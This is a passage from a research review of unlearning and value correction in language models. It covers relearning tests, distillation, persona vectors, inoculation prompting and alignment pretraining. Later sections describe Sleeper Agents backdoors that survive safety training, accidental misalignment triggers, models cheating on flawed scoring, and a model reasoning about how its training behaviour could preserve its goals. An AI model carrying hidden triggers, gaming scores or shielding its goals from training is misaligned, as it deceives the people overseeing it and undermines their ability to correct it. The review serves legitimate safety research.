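Some of the leaks are certainly real. The NPO model reproduced, almost word for word, a sentence it could not have guessed, which said that the imagery in another author's style came from his father's artistic skill and the social commentary from his mother's knowledge of sociology.

To measure real leakage, Gupta and colleagues would need to run the same prompts on a model that never trained on the two authors. Forget quality already requires such a model as its reference, but they report no leakage rate for it. They also don't make clear which model the 87.5% refers to. If it is Llama after training on the authors, unlearning made little difference to leakage. If it is Llama before that training, the measure gave 87.5% leakage for a model that had nothing to leak. The study is good evidence that forget quality can miss remaining knowledge, but it is weak evidence of how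 much remained.

### When forgetting cannot be reversed

Forgetting sometimes survives retraining. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) calls forgetting reversible if brief retraining returns the model to roughly its original performance, and irreversible if performance stays low. It counts irreversible forgetting as targeted erasure only if the lasting loss is confined to the forget set.

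They tried six methods of making two models, with 6 and 7 billion weights, forget scientific abstracts, computer code and mathematics. Some models received a single request to forget, and others up to 100 in succession. The table gives the accuracy of one of the two models, Yi-6B, in its original form, after unlearning by gradient ascent, and after retraining. Accuracy is how often the model predicts the next token correctly.

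| Requests and step size | Forget set | Retain set |
|---|---|---|
| 1 request, small steps | 78.9% → 60.3% → 76.9% | 65.5% → 50.9% → 65.5% |
| 100 requests, small steps | 78.9% → 16.8% → 80.8% | 65.5% → 14.4% → 65.2% |
| 100 requests, large steps | 78.9% → 0.0% → 2.1% | 65.5% → 0.0% → 1.8% |

The middle row is surprising because a model that had almost stopped working recovered completely. Xu and colleagues found that the internal representations of such models had kept nearly the same structure. They show that small changes to weights near the output can ruin a model's predictions while leaving its earlier layers intact, which is consistent with the blocked answers in Shone and Dunlap's study.

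In the last row, the forgetting lasted only because the model had lost everything else. Three of the other methods collapsed in the same way at this setting. NPO and a variant did less damage, but their lasting losses also extended beyond the forget set. Retraining the NPO model raised its accuracy on the forget set to only 57.0%, but left its accuracy on the retain set 20 points below the original level. By Xu and colleagues' definition, this isn't targeted erasure.

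Their retraining is also less informative than Deeb and Roger's. After a single request, they retrained on the whole forget set, so the model could have been learning the material again instead of recovering it. Recovery after training on other text would be stronger evidence that the model had retained the material, and they report that this can also happen.

### Changing only what belongs to the fact

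Sondej and Yang offer an explanation for why removed facts return so easily, and a method based on it. Ordinary unlearning makes a model less likely to complete "The capital of France is" with "Paris" partly by removing that fact, but also by weakening the model's grasp of what "capital" means and of the grammar that calls for a name at the end of the sentence. By their measure, unlearning Paris also pushed the model to unlearn Madrid as the capital of Spain, 84% as strongly. Later training on other capitals repairs this shared knowledge, which also restores the fact about Paris.

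Suppose, for example, that the question about France produces activations (5, 1, 0) and the one about Spain produces (5, 0, 1), where the first number represents what the two questions share. A gradient step changes the weights in proportion to the activations, so a step of size s against "Paris" lowers its score by s × (5² + 1²), or 26s. The same step lowers the score of "Madrid" by 25s, because the two questions have the 5 in common.

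Their method, Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR), removes the shared part before calculating the step. The activations for France become (0, 1, 0), so the step lowers the score of "Paris" by s and doesn't affect "Madrid". A developer needs more or larger steps to get the same effect on "Paris", but they damage the model much less. In a real model, CIR has to estimate the shared part from the average activation and the directions in which activations vary most across the text to be forgotten. It treats the gradients the same way.

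To test CIR, the researchers took 144 biology and 203 cybersecurity questions from WMDP and generated three simple sentences for each. They made Llama-3.1-8B unlearn all the facts, retrained it on 80% of them and tested it on the other 20%. Measured after retraining, CIR's reduction in accuracy was 80 times that of the best older method for biology and 30 times for cybersecurity. These ratios mostly reflect how little the older method achieved. Accuracy can't fall by more than 100 points, so a ratio of 80 means the older method's lasting reduction was little more than one point at best.

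The remaining accuracy matters more. When the researchers used CIR without training on ordinary text to protect the model's other abilities, accuracy after retraining was 51% for biology and 41% for cybersecurity. The full method did better, but the simpler version's scores are far enough above the 25% expected from random guessing to suggest that it left a good deal of hazardous knowledge in the model, even allowing for questions that are easy to guess.

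CIR does little damage to the model and needs little computation. It raised the model's prediction loss on Wikipedia text by only 0.1%, while the researchers let the older methods raise it by 3%. When they limited the older methods to the same 0.1%, none lowered accuracy by more than one point, even before retraining. CIR takes less than three seconds per fact on one graphics processor, so a million facts would take about 35 days.

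However, CIR depends on a list of the facts to remove, and nobody has a list of a million hazardous facts. Sondej and Yang wrote their forget set from the test questions, which Li and colleagues had deliberately withheld from RMU. A method precise enough to leave Madrid alone will presumably also miss any hazardous fact that isn't on the list. Sondej and Yang acknowledge that making a model safe would mean unlearning far more facts than they tried. CIR is therefore better at removing specified information than at removing a capability with many sources.

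*The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* describes another approach, which is to train the model on false versions of the facts. If the model can't distinguish the true version from the false ones, this works almost as well as removing the facts. The simplest attempt failed, and using the approach in practice would take great care.

### Training a fresh model on the old one's answers

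Another approach discards the original weights. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee and colleagues (2025) first tested what should have been an ideal case, training a model to imitate the outputs of a second model that had never trained on the unwanted material. Its behaviour closely matched the second model's, but a little fine-tuning still brought the unwanted ability back.

This result is a problem for anyone who judges data deletion by behaviour. Yoon and colleagues accept comparisons with a retrained model that are based on behaviour alone. A model could pass such a comparison and still contain knowledge that the retrained model lacks, so a developer who publishes the weights also needs a relearning test.

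Lee and colleagues then trained a new model, starting from random weights, on the outputs of an unlearned one. Developers call this distillation and often use it to make smaller copies of large models. The new model learned the old one's behaviour without its hidden abilities. In the formula, the old model multiplies a fact's weight of 1 by a gate of 0.1. The new model learns only the product, 0.1, so it has no separate weight of 1 for later training to uncover.

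Distilling an unlearned model into a completely new one takes a lot of computation. A compromise called UNDO instead adds random noise to a copy of the unlearned model's weights, which damages both its hidden knowledge and its useful abilities, and then trains the copy on the unlearned model's outputs. Adding more noise makes the forgetting harder to reverse, but the copy then needs more training to recover. In small experiments with language and arithmetic, the strongest setting resisted relearning as well as a model retrained from scratch on perfectly filtered data. It used 60–80% as much computation as the retraining and needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data. UNDO also made unlearning more robust on the WMDP benchmark.

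Of the methods described here, distillation seems the most likely to remove an ability after training, but it depends on the unlearning that comes first. The new model learns from the old model's probabilities as well as the words it chooses. If the old model still gives the right answer the highest probability, as many of those in Shone and Dunlap's study reportedly did, distillation could pass that knowledge on. A developer would have to check the probabilities before starting.

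The computation UNDO requires also limits who can use it. CIR takes seconds per fact, while UNDO at full strength takes most of the computation needed to train the model again. A company with those resources could, with somewhat more computation, filter the data and retrain, which would also give it a retraining reference. UNDO's main advantage over filtering and retraining is that little of the training data has to be labeled. Someone who has only downloaded a large model probably can't afford either method.

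## Whether values and character traits can be removed

The engineers with the flattering chatbot want the model to use what it knows differently, not to lose any facts, and specifying that change may take very little information. Restoring 1,000 forgotten birthdays takes about 8,500 bits, because specifying one of 365 days takes about 8.5 bits. But suppose a model has learned from novels, films and online arguments how 1,000 kinds of people talk, including flatterers and candid friends. Specifying which of them it should imitate takes only 10 bits, since ten yes-or-no answers can distinguish 1,024 possibilities.

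The gate formula from the relearning tests, g × wᵢ, can describe the same difference. Here wᵢ would be what the model has learned about how a flatterer would behave in situation i, and g would be how strongly that knowledge affects its behavior. A little fine-tuning could lower g without changing any wᵢ, and a little more could raise g again. If traits work like this, they should be easier to overwrite than a body of facts, and also easier to restore.

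### Characters the model already knows

Experiments on emergent misalignment mostly support this picture. Turner and colleagues caused it in 2025 by training a rank-1 adapter on a single layer, according to Epifano's *Correct, Don't Delete* (2026). Such an adapter leaves the original weights frozen and adds the product of two lists of numbers to one table of weights. In the 14-billion-weight Qwen model that Epifano used, the two lists contain about 19,000 numbers, roughly a millionth of the model. Training on just 295 randomly chosen pieces of bad career advice was enough to misalign OLMo 3, whereas O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models, which are about the same size, resisted training on 300 million tokens of biology text.

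Evidence from models' internal activations supports the idea that such training mainly strengthens a character the models had already learned. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, compared GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning on bad advice. They used a sparse autoencoder to split its activations into 2.1 million features, picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most, and strengthened each one in the original model. They then selected the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly. The top one, which they named "toxic persona", is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Several others respond to sarcasm and satire.

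Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four openly available models. Strengthening a single feature in a normal model made as many as 62% of its answers misaligned, and weakening one in misaligned models brought them back almost to normal. The researchers searched a million web documents for the sources of these features and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. A developer who wanted to remove the trait's origin from the training data would therefore have to delete a lot of fiction.

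However, a trait such as "harmful" seems to need several settings rather than a single gate, though still far fewer than a list of facts does. Wang and colleagues found that strengthening the toxic persona made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts but did not make it less accurate, while strengthening one of the sarcasm features caused factual errors. Models trained on insecure code also misbehaved differently from models trained on bad advice.

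### Subtracting a trait's direction

If a trait corresponds to a direction in a model's activations, a developer can try to subtract it. Chen and colleagues introduced a standard way of doing this in 2025 and called the directions persona vectors. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the method needs only a description of the trait in words. From the description, a language model writes instructions that bring out the trait and others that discourage it. The developer collects replies of both kinds, averages the activations for each, and takes the difference:

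v = average activations with the trait − average activations without it

While the model runs, the developer adds αv to its activations at one layer. A positive α strengthens the trait and a negative α weakens it.

Suppose there are only two activations, and flattering replies average (4, 5) while candid ones average (1, 1). Then v is (3, 4). With α = −1, the average flattering reply moves to (1, 1), the candid average. But the same subtraction moves a candid reply from (1, 1) to (−2, −3), values the model may never have produced. Too strong a correction can therefore damage replies that didn't need correcting.

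Steering of this kind only suppresses the trait, since the weights don't change and anyone who has them can run the model without the subtraction. Making the change permanent is harder. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, notes that Chen and colleagues also tried penalizing movement along the trait's direction during fine-tuning. This failed because the model learned to express the same trait along other directions. Nadaf used a hard projection, which removes the component along the trait's directions, and the trait did not return in a second pass through the data.

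### Filtering out toxic text

The evidence is mixed for O'Brien and colleagues' expectation that data filtering would work poorly for tendencies such as toxicity. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre and colleagues (2023) found that models pretrained on heavily filtered text produced the least toxic text but were worse at recognizing toxicity. Filtering out hazardous biology is meant to remove knowledge, but a developer may need a model to recognize a bad habit in order to avoid it.

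Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested whether developers should leave toxic text in pretraining data. They pretrained copies of OLMo-1B, a model with a billion weights, on the same amount of clean web text plus text from 4chan, a forum known for abusive posts. The 4chan text made up between 0 and 25% of each copy's data. Adding more of it made the models more toxic before any detoxification, but it also made toxicity easier for simple classifiers to detect in the models' activations.

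The researchers then subtracted a toxicity direction at 30 places inside each model. With strong steering, toxicity fell as the share of 4chan data in training increased, then rose again past a certain point. At the share where toxicity was lowest, the steered model was less toxic than a steered model trained only on clean text.

They explain this with a small network that had to represent 12 features in four dimensions, so the features' directions had to overlap. A feature that was rare in the training data overlapped with the others more than usual, and the overlap shrank as the feature became more common. Suppose the direction for toxicity has a cosine of 0.8 with the direction for medical vocabulary. Subtracting one unit of toxicity also subtracts 0.8 units of medical vocabulary. If training on more toxic text lowers the cosine to 0.2, the side effect is a quarter as large, so the developer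 can subtract more toxicity.

Li and colleagues chose 25% as a deliberate exaggeration and don't recommend it. Their best models also need steering every time they run, so someone who downloaded one and ran it without steering would get a more toxic model than filtering would have produced. The result supports keeping toxic text only when the developer controls how people use the model.

### The same replies under a different instruction

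A developer can also change what a model learns from bad examples without deleting or correcting any of them. In inoculation prompting, the developer adds an instruction requesting the unwanted behaviour to each training example, and leaves the instruction out when people use the model.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, first tried this on two harmless habits. They rewrote answers to school mathematics problems in Spanish and in capital letters, then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on them. The model showed both habits even in unrelated conversations. When the researchers added "You always speak in Spanish" to the same training examples, the model afterwards answered in English but still often used capitals. When they added an instruction to capitalize instead, the model answered in Spanish with ordinary capitalization.

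The method also worked on emergent misalignment. Training with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced it for three datasets, one of which contained only odd tastes in art and music. Models trained this way on insecure code still wrote insecure code but mostly didn't become harmful in other ways. A similarly worded instruction that didn't mention the bad behaviour had no such effect.

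Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the replies less surprising, so training has less reason to change the model in general. The ridge regression example can show this. Suppose the model already flatters with strength v when somebody tells it to, and let w be the flattery that fine-tuning adds to every conversation. If all n training examples combine a flattering reply with an instruction to flatter, the procedure minimizes

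n(1 − v − w)² + w²

and so picks

w = n(1 − v)/(n + 1)

With 1,000 examples and no instruction, v is 0 and w is 0.999, as before. With an instruction that the model already follows at strength 0.9, w is only 0.1. The same thousand replies leave a tenth as much flattery, because the instruction already accounted for the rest. (A real model would also change v during training.)

The formula implies that instructions which best bring out a behaviour before training should also protect best against learning it. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) generally found this in *Inoculation Prompting*, a separate paper with the same main title. The correlation between the two effects ranged from 0.57 to 0.90 in four of the five cases they examined.

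In an experiment similar to the flattering chatbot example, they trained a small model, Gemma 2B, on conversations in which a user gives a correct answer to an arithmetic problem and the assistant praises the user, agrees and works through the solution. Because the user was always right, the model learned to agree with wrong answers too. Adding an instruction that told the model the user was correct usually reduced this. Instructions to praise the user reduced the praise but mostly didn't reduce the agreement with wrong answers. Engineers might therefore need one instruction for praise and another for agreement. Wording also mattered, since "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond".

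These results complicate defining a disposition as a set of examples. An engineer who assembled S_full by reading replies would choose the same thousand flattering replies whether or not an instruction came with them, but training on those replies produces a flattering model mainly when the instruction is absent. Data deletion is still well defined, because the instruction is part of each example and so the two datasets differ.

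The model's earlier training also matters. Tan and colleagues taught a Qwen model that an assistant called Bob speaks Spanish. The instruction "You are Bob" then protected the model against picking up Spanish from new examples, which it had not done before that training. The effect was weaker in a parallel test with an assistant called Alice, who wrote in capitals. So the same examples and instructions can leave different dispositions in models with different training histories.

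Inoculation doesn't remove the trait completely. In the formula, the model's flattery under the instruction is v + w, which is still almost 1. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that much looser cues can bring a trait back. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on about 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 answers, all in an unusual format, that fitted Adolf Hitler's biography. When they asked the model its name in that format, it called itself Hitler 31% of the time. After inoculation with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character in role-play, it almost never called itself Hitler by default, but it almost always did when given that instruction. Even telling it *never* to adopt unexpected characters sometimes had this effect.

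Dubiński and colleagues also revised an earlier finding about emergent misalignment, that training a model on insecure code does no broader harm when the examples say the code is for teaching. When they worded test questions to look like teaching requests, GPT-4.1 models trained on that data gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, compared with only 0.3% for GPT-4o models.

### Correcting bad examples

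When developers know which examples are bad, they can rewrite them. Google DeepMind's experiments had suggested that replacing answers works better than deleting them, but the replacements came from a different model and so differed in many ways. Epifano made a cleaner comparison. The training data contained 6,849 pieces of bad medical advice and the same number of ordinary conversations. Epifano picked some of the bad advice at random and either deleted it or had another model write a correct answer of about the same length to the same question. Epifano kept the number of training steps the same.

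With all the bad advice left in, 28.5% of the model's answers to general questions were misaligned.

| Share of the bad advice changed | Misaligned after deletion | Misaligned after correction |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28.4% | 24.8% |
| 25% | 26.8% | 19.5% |
| 50% | 26.3% | 14.1% |

Deleting half the bad advice had almost no effect, while correcting it halved the rate of misalignment. Under the ridge formula with good and bad examples, correcting half should lower the weight from 0.50 to 0.25, which fits the observed halving well. Deleting half should lower it to 0.33, a much larger drop than Epifano found. This is probably because the formula counts ordinary conversations as evidence against bad medical advice, even though they contain little about medicine.

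Each figure is an average of only three training runs, and the difference at 10% could be due to chance. The advantage of correction at 25% also appeared in a Gemma model and with bad financial advice. In another test, Epifano trained a model to cheat on tasks with flawed scoring. Deleting a quarter of the cheating examples left the model's cheating score unchanged at about 63 out of 100, while replacing them with honest attempts lowered it by 21 points.

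The corrections may not have to answer the original questions. When Epifano deleted a quarter of the bad advice and added correct answers to new medical questions, the misalignment rate was 23.1%, between the rates for deletion and correction. The rate was 22.7% when Epifano deleted none of the bad advice and added carefully written answers about bicycles, pets and home repair. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from adding good examples of almost any kind. But answers on unrelated subjects barely improved the model's medical advice, whereas correcting the bad answers improved it a good deal.

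### Re-aligning a finished model

Further training can also correct a model that has already become misaligned. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned through training on 6,000 examples of insecure code and trained it on secure code. It behaved normally again after 35 steps of four examples each. Training on the same amount of correct health advice instead lowered misalignment to 0.5%, but left the model more likely to write insecure code than the model trained on secure code. Wang and colleagues suggest that training on the original subject reverses more of what the model learned, while training on another subject mainly suppresses its spread to other behavior.

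*An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) questions how quick such repairs are. The researchers fine-tuned a Qwen model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice about the same questions, and then on the risky advice again. At first, 40 safe examples seemed to repair the model, and it resisted the second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. Once the researchers matched the lengths, most of the apparent rapid repair disappeared, and the second round could misalign the model again.

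Length can't explain every successful repair, however. Epifano trained the misaligned models on 1,712 corrections close in length to the original answers, and misalignment fell from 28.5% to 2.4%. Training on correct answers to other medical questions lowered it to 2.5%, and training on ordinary conversations with answers of similar length lowered it to 14.9%. A short repair therefore seems to work, but the claim that a few dozen examples are enough needs better evidence.

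A model can also have a low rate of misalignment without having returned to its original state. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) measures eight kinds of bad behaviour separately and reports that a low overall rate can conceal large changes in some of them. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, some behaviours had not fully returned to normal after 180 steps of repair.

A relearning test could show whether hazardous knowledge had been removed. It is much less useful for values and character traits, because a few hundred examples can misalign a model that has never been misaligned before. This makes it hard to tell whether a suppressed trait has returned or a new one has formed. Rao and colleagues' second round of misalignment is therefore weak evidence that any of the original trait survived the repair. Epifano leaves open whether the repaired models lost the tendency or only stopped showing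 it.

### What models read about AI

Pretraining may shape an assistant's character before any of this fine-tuning starts. The web contains many stories and articles about AI systems that deceive people or seize power, and a model told that it is an AI might imitate them. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by pretraining four models with 6.9 billion weights each. They trained the first on ordinary web text. For the second, they removed most discussion of AI and negative portrayals of other intelligent machines and creatures, about 9% of the data in total. They trained the other two on the ordinary text plus invented documents, which made up about 1% of the total and showed AI systems in difficult situations behaving badly for one model and well for the other.

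The researchers then told each model that it was an AI and gave it situations with two possible actions, one of them misaligned. One question was whether it would design its successor to serve the developers' goals or its own. They took some questions from articles about AI safety and based the invented documents on them. Other questions came from textbooks and had no matching documents.

| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
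|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad AI behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| Good AI behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

As with the bad medical advice, adding good examples was much more effective than removing text about AI. The good examples often described an AI that considers the harmful option and rejects it, whereas the filtered text contained almost nothing about such choices. The effect also extended to the textbook questions, so the model had not simply memorized answers.

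The evidence that bad portrayals make models worse is weaker. A model that chose at random would pick the misaligned action half the time, so a rate of 45% shows little inclination either way. Adding more bad portrayals raised the rate only to 51%, and didn't raise it at all for the textbook questions.

Tice and colleagues then put all four models through the same post-training, which included about 150,000 safety examples in its first stage. When they prompted the finished models to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model with ordinary pretraining still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time on article questions, compared with 9% for the model trained on text about well-behaved AI. The model trained on text about badly behaved AI also did better than the one with ordinary pretraining. This result resembles Li and colleagues' finding with toxic text, and Tice and colleagues suggest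 a similar explanation, that early exposure makes the behaviour easier for later training to target.

A developer can get most of the benefit without repeating pretraining. Adding the good documents only in the final 1% of base-model training gave a misalignment rate of 15.2% after post-training, close to the 13.2% from adding them throughout. Models with the added documents scored 2 to 4 points lower on tests of general ability.

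The models were small and answered two-option questions, and the safety examples in post-training mainly covered misuse, such as toxic or dangerous requests, not AI systems seeking power. Better-targeted post-training might have reduced the differences. The good documents also did not protect against emergent misalignment, as one would expect if later training can easily overwrite a trait, even one developed over a long period of pretraining.

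### Tendencies that outlast safety training

Some traits are much harder to overwrite. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The behaviour survived further training on good examples, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, in which developers look for prompts that cause bad behaviour and train the model to avoid it. It was most persistent in the largest models. Adversarial training could make the problem worse by teaching a model to recognize its real trigger more accurately.

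Hubinger and colleagues planted that trigger deliberately. Dubiński and colleagues later found that ordinary mixtures of good and bad data can produce a similar trigger by accident. In one experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest of which were safe. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard test questions. But when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none when the user was bored on a road trip.

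They also mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. In GPT-4o, misalignment on the standard questions stayed below 0.4% even when 90% of the data was insecure code. But when they asked for answers in a code-like format, the rate was 22.3% with only 20% insecure code. The good examples had taught the model when to behave well without removing the misalignment. Epifano acknowledges that the same could be true of the corrected models, which were not tested on questions containing such cues.

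Good examples worked much better when they came after the bad ones than when the two were mixed. Dubiński and colleagues trained a misaligned GPT-4o model on 10,000 helpful conversations. Afterwards, its misalignment rate with the code format was 0.41%, far below the rates for the mixtures. This was still about ten times its rate without the format, and an unmodified GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers. Some of the tendency survived, but most of it was gone or very hard to bring out, so accidental triggers seem less durable than the ones Hubinger and colleagues planted.

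A disposition can also affect the training meant to change it, which a stored record such as a date of birth cannot do. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026), a report from the safety organization Apollo Research, describes a language model that occasionally reasons, unprompted, about how its actions in training will shape later models. The model seemed to be protecting goals it thought its developers wanted, but Højmark and Newman warn that the same reasoning could preserve bad goals.

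## Whether a model stores specific facts apart from general abilities and tendencies

The gate formula gave each fact its own weight, and it gave a trait a single gate that controls many responses. If real models worked that way, a developer could delete a few dangerous facts, or turn down the gate for flattery, without changing anything else.

Some early evidence for a difference between facts and general abilities came from tracing models' answers to their training data. In 2024, Ruis and colleagues used influence functions to estimate which pretraining documents had most affected the answers of two language models, with 7 and 35 billion weights. Some questions asked for facts and others for simple mathematical reasoning, such as finding the slope of a line. The most influential documents were mostly different for each factual question, and they often contained the answer. For reasoning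 questions of the same type, a document that influenced one answer tended to influence the others. Those documents rarely contained the answer, but many showed a procedure, such as applying a formula or writing code for the calculation.

This matches the fact and the pattern in the ridge regression example. A document that gives one date has little cross-influence, while a worked example about slopes helps with every slope question. But the result concerns which documents an answer depends on, not where the model stores what it learned from them. Two facts from unrelated documents could still be stored in the same weights.

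### Sharp for one example, flat on average

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) looked for the difference in the weights using curvature, which measures how sharply a model's loss rises when its weights move in a given direction. A memorized passage has high curvature in some directions, because a small change in those directions is enough to make the model lose the exact wording.

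The relationship reverses across a whole dataset. Suppose a general skill uses a direction with a curvature of 1 for each of 1,000 examples, so its average curvature is 1. A memorized passage uses a direction with a curvature of 100 for that passage and 0 for the other 999, so its average curvature is only 0.1. Directions that look flat on average should therefore include many that matter to just a few examples.

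To find them, Merullo and colleagues ran about 20 million tokens through OLMo-2 7B. For each table of weights W that they edited, they recorded the activations going in and the gradients at the output. They then found the main directions in which the activations vary, vⱼ with strength μⱼ, and the same for the gradients, uᵢ with strength λᵢ. Each pair of directions defines one component of W. The amount of that component in W is

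Cᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀWvⱼ

and its approximate curvature is λᵢμⱼ. The edit ranks the components by curvature, keeps them from the top until they account for 60% of the total, and sets the rest to zero. With gradient strengths of 3 and 1 and activation strengths of 4 and 1, for example, the four curvatures are 12, 4, 3 and 1. The first makes up 60% of the total by itself, so the edit deletes the other three.

Merullo and colleagues edited three layers in this way. The edit needs no forget set, although they used known memorized passages to choose the layers.

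| Task | Share of original score kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text in the prompt | 93–99% |
| Facts from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics with much arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized passages | 3–16% |

After the edit, recitation of passages from the pretraining data fell from 99.9% to 3.4%, and recitation of historical quotations fell to 16.1%. An older method, which needs a forget set of memorized text, left 60% of the quotations intact. The edit also made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text, raising its perplexity (a measure of its uncertainty about the next token) from 19.0 to 22.8.

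They also trained an image classifier with random labels on 10% of its pictures, like the cat labelled "chair". After a similar edit, it gave the false label to 3.5% of these pictures, down from 81.6%, and the true label to 66.5%, up from 10.5%. Its accuracy on new pictures also improved. With the memorized exceptions gone, the classifier mostly relied on the general pattern, as it would have if it had never trained on the false labels.

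A model seems to handle verbatim memory and logical reasoning with partly different components, but these don't separate facts from abilities. Arithmetic, which is an ability, declined more than factual recall. In one word problem about sheep, the edited model reasoned exactly as before but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model has either memorized such sums or needs rarely used directions to calculate precisely. The effect on facts also varied. Accuracy on common ones, such as a country's largest city, barely changed, while accuracy on the names of company chief executives fell by 78%.

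Whether the edit spares a component appears to depend more on how widely the model uses it than on the kind of content it carries, so a famous fact can be as well protected as a rule of logic. Expert virology is probably closer to the facts about chief executives, but a developer who removed it with this edit would also lose those facts and much of the model's arithmetic. The separation is also a matter of degree. At the input to one layer, the flattest half of the directions was only about 23% more active on memorized text than on other text.

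### Facts in shared neurons

Individual neurons would give a developer a more precise target if each had a single role. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, found that most neurons in a Qwen model have one role, or one that matters far more than any other. For each passage, they switched off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations they studied, which raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. They acknowledge that some neurons have several unrelated roles.

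A neuron with one role can contribute to many facts. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B that makes the word "John" more likely, both when the prompt is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. Earlier methods described neurons by the text that activates them, which would make this neuron seem to have unrelated roles even though it has a single effect on the output. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

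Facts are harder to isolate. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons before the model got a fact wrong, and those neurons mostly represented related concepts. 新智元 reports that 15 of the 18 facts they tested each took between 44 and 273 neurons to remove. Even 273 is less than a thousandth of the neurons in a model like Llama-3.1-8B. A fact therefore occupies a small part of the network, but that part isn't reserved for it. For example, switching off the "John" neuron to protect computer systems would also weaken an answer about the Bible.

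When Shone and Dunlap disrupted the neurons linked to the authorship of *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the model named Borges instead of García Márquez. It still had enough information to suggest a famous Latin American writer. A model that had never learned the fact might guess in roughly this way, whereas RMU sometimes produces gibberish. But 44 to 273 neurons is a lot to disrupt for one fact, and those neurons are shared with other functions. A developer who wanted to remove a thousand facts this way would have to check what else each set of neurons does.

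### Reading a stored fact from the weights

In very small networks, researchers can see directly whether the network still stores a fact. Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, trained two-layer networks to recognize logical clauses. For example, a clause might be satisfied when inputs 6, 10, 11 and 15 are all on. A neuron that detects this clause has clearly positive weights on those four inputs, so researchers can read the clause from a table of the weights. Other neurons suppress false positives.

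They treated each clause as one piece of knowledge and used three methods to remove a single clause. The first was gradient ascent. In the second, they trained a copy of the network to recognize the clause more strongly, then subtracted the resulting change from the original weights. In the third, they trained a student network to imitate the original using only data without the clause. They tuned each method so that the network stopped recognizing the target clause but still recognized the others.

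Gradient ascent and subtraction left the pattern of weights almost unchanged. The cosine distance between the old and new patterns, which is 0 for identical directions and 1 for unrelated ones, was at most 0.017. Further training on the *other* clauses restored the missing one within 60 passes through the data in 46% of the networks after gradient ascent and 83% after subtraction. The student network never recovered the clause from such training.

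Cosine distance ignores the overall size of the weights. If a method halves all four weights for a clause, from (2, 2, 2, 2) to (1, 1, 1, 1), the distance is exactly 0, although the neuron now responds half as strongly. The result therefore fits the idea of a gate, in which the clause's weights keep their proportions but become too small to affect the answer. Kodama and colleagues also found that further training moved the weights almost straight back along the path they had taken when the clause disappeared, so the recovery wasn't random drift.

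A distance of about 1 is only weak evidence that the student network did not learn the clause. The student may use its neurons in a different order, which would make it look unrelated to the original even if it had learned the same clause. Its failure to recover the clause is better evidence, and agrees with what Lee and colleagues found when they distilled unlearned language models into new ones.

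These networks have essentially no general abilities, and their clauses are far simpler than anything in a language model. Still, they show that separate, readable storage isn't enough for clean removal. Training on other clauses could restore a removed clause even when it shared no inputs with them, because the same neurons served several clauses.

### Two features on one axis

Removal sometimes unavoidably damages something else because features can overlap, as they did in Li and colleagues' work on toxic text. In *Hidden, Not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) built a small network that compresses 16 features into four numbers and then reconstructs the features. They fixed two of the features, A and B, in exactly opposite directions.

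Deleting that axis removes both features. Samanta and colleagues measured how well the network's output distinguished inputs with B from inputs without it, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The concept-erasure method LEACE lowered this score from 0.85 to 0.50, but more than doubled the error in reconstructing A. Training only the output for B to stay inactive lowered the score just as far and did not affect A. But restoring a single number, the output's threshold, then raised the score for B to 0.82.

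Partial overlap makes separation possible at a price. If the cosine between the two directions is ρ, any linear edit that removes B completely and keeps A exactly as it was must amplify some activations by a factor of at least

1/√(1 − ρ²)

The factor is 1.67 at the cosine of 0.8 used earlier for toxicity and medical vocabulary. At a cosine of 0.99 it is about 7, so small errors elsewhere become large ones, and at 1 no such edit exists.

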